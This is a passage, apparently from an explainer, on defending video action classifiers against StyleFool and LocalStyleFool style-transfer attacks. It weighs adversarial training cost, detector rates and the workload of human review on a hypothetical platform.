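The main obstacle to training on restyled videos would be time. At *StyleFool*'s 21 to 28 minutes per clip, a single machine would take six to nine months to restyle all of UCF-101 once. A network trained in advance for each style could do it much faster. Cao and colleagues tried such networks in a small pilot study, where about 75% of the restyled videos fooled the classifier without further changes. A defender could use the same networks to make training videos.

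### Detection and human review

A platform could also try to detect restyled videos and have people check them. Cao and colleagues tested a detector trained to recognise pictures made by image generators. It caught only 27% to 29% of *StyleFool*'s videos, but wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real ones.

Programs that recognise artistic styles, such as realism or romanticism, are unlikely to do better. *StyleFool* takes its styles from ordinary footage, so neither the original nor the altered video has a style that looks out of place. To detect *LocalStyleFool*, Cao and colleagues suggest looking for abrupt changes of colour where two restyled regions meet. They didn't test this, and a detector would have to distinguish these changes from real edges, such as where a white shirt meets a green lawn.

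People would recognise the action in most restyled videos, so they could see that the classifier's label was wrong. Cao and colleagues consider human review too expensive on a large scale, but a detector could reduce the work. Suppose a platform receives a million ten-second clips, of which 1,000 are *StyleFool* attacks. At the rates Cao and colleagues measured, the detector would flag about 280 of the attacks and between 2,400 and 6,200 of the other clips. Reviewers could watch the flagged clips in 7 to 18 hours, compared with almost 2,800 hours for the full million.

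More than 700 of the attacks would still get through. There could also be many more false alarms on a real platform, because the test used unaltered clips as its real videos, while many innocent uploads have colour filters.
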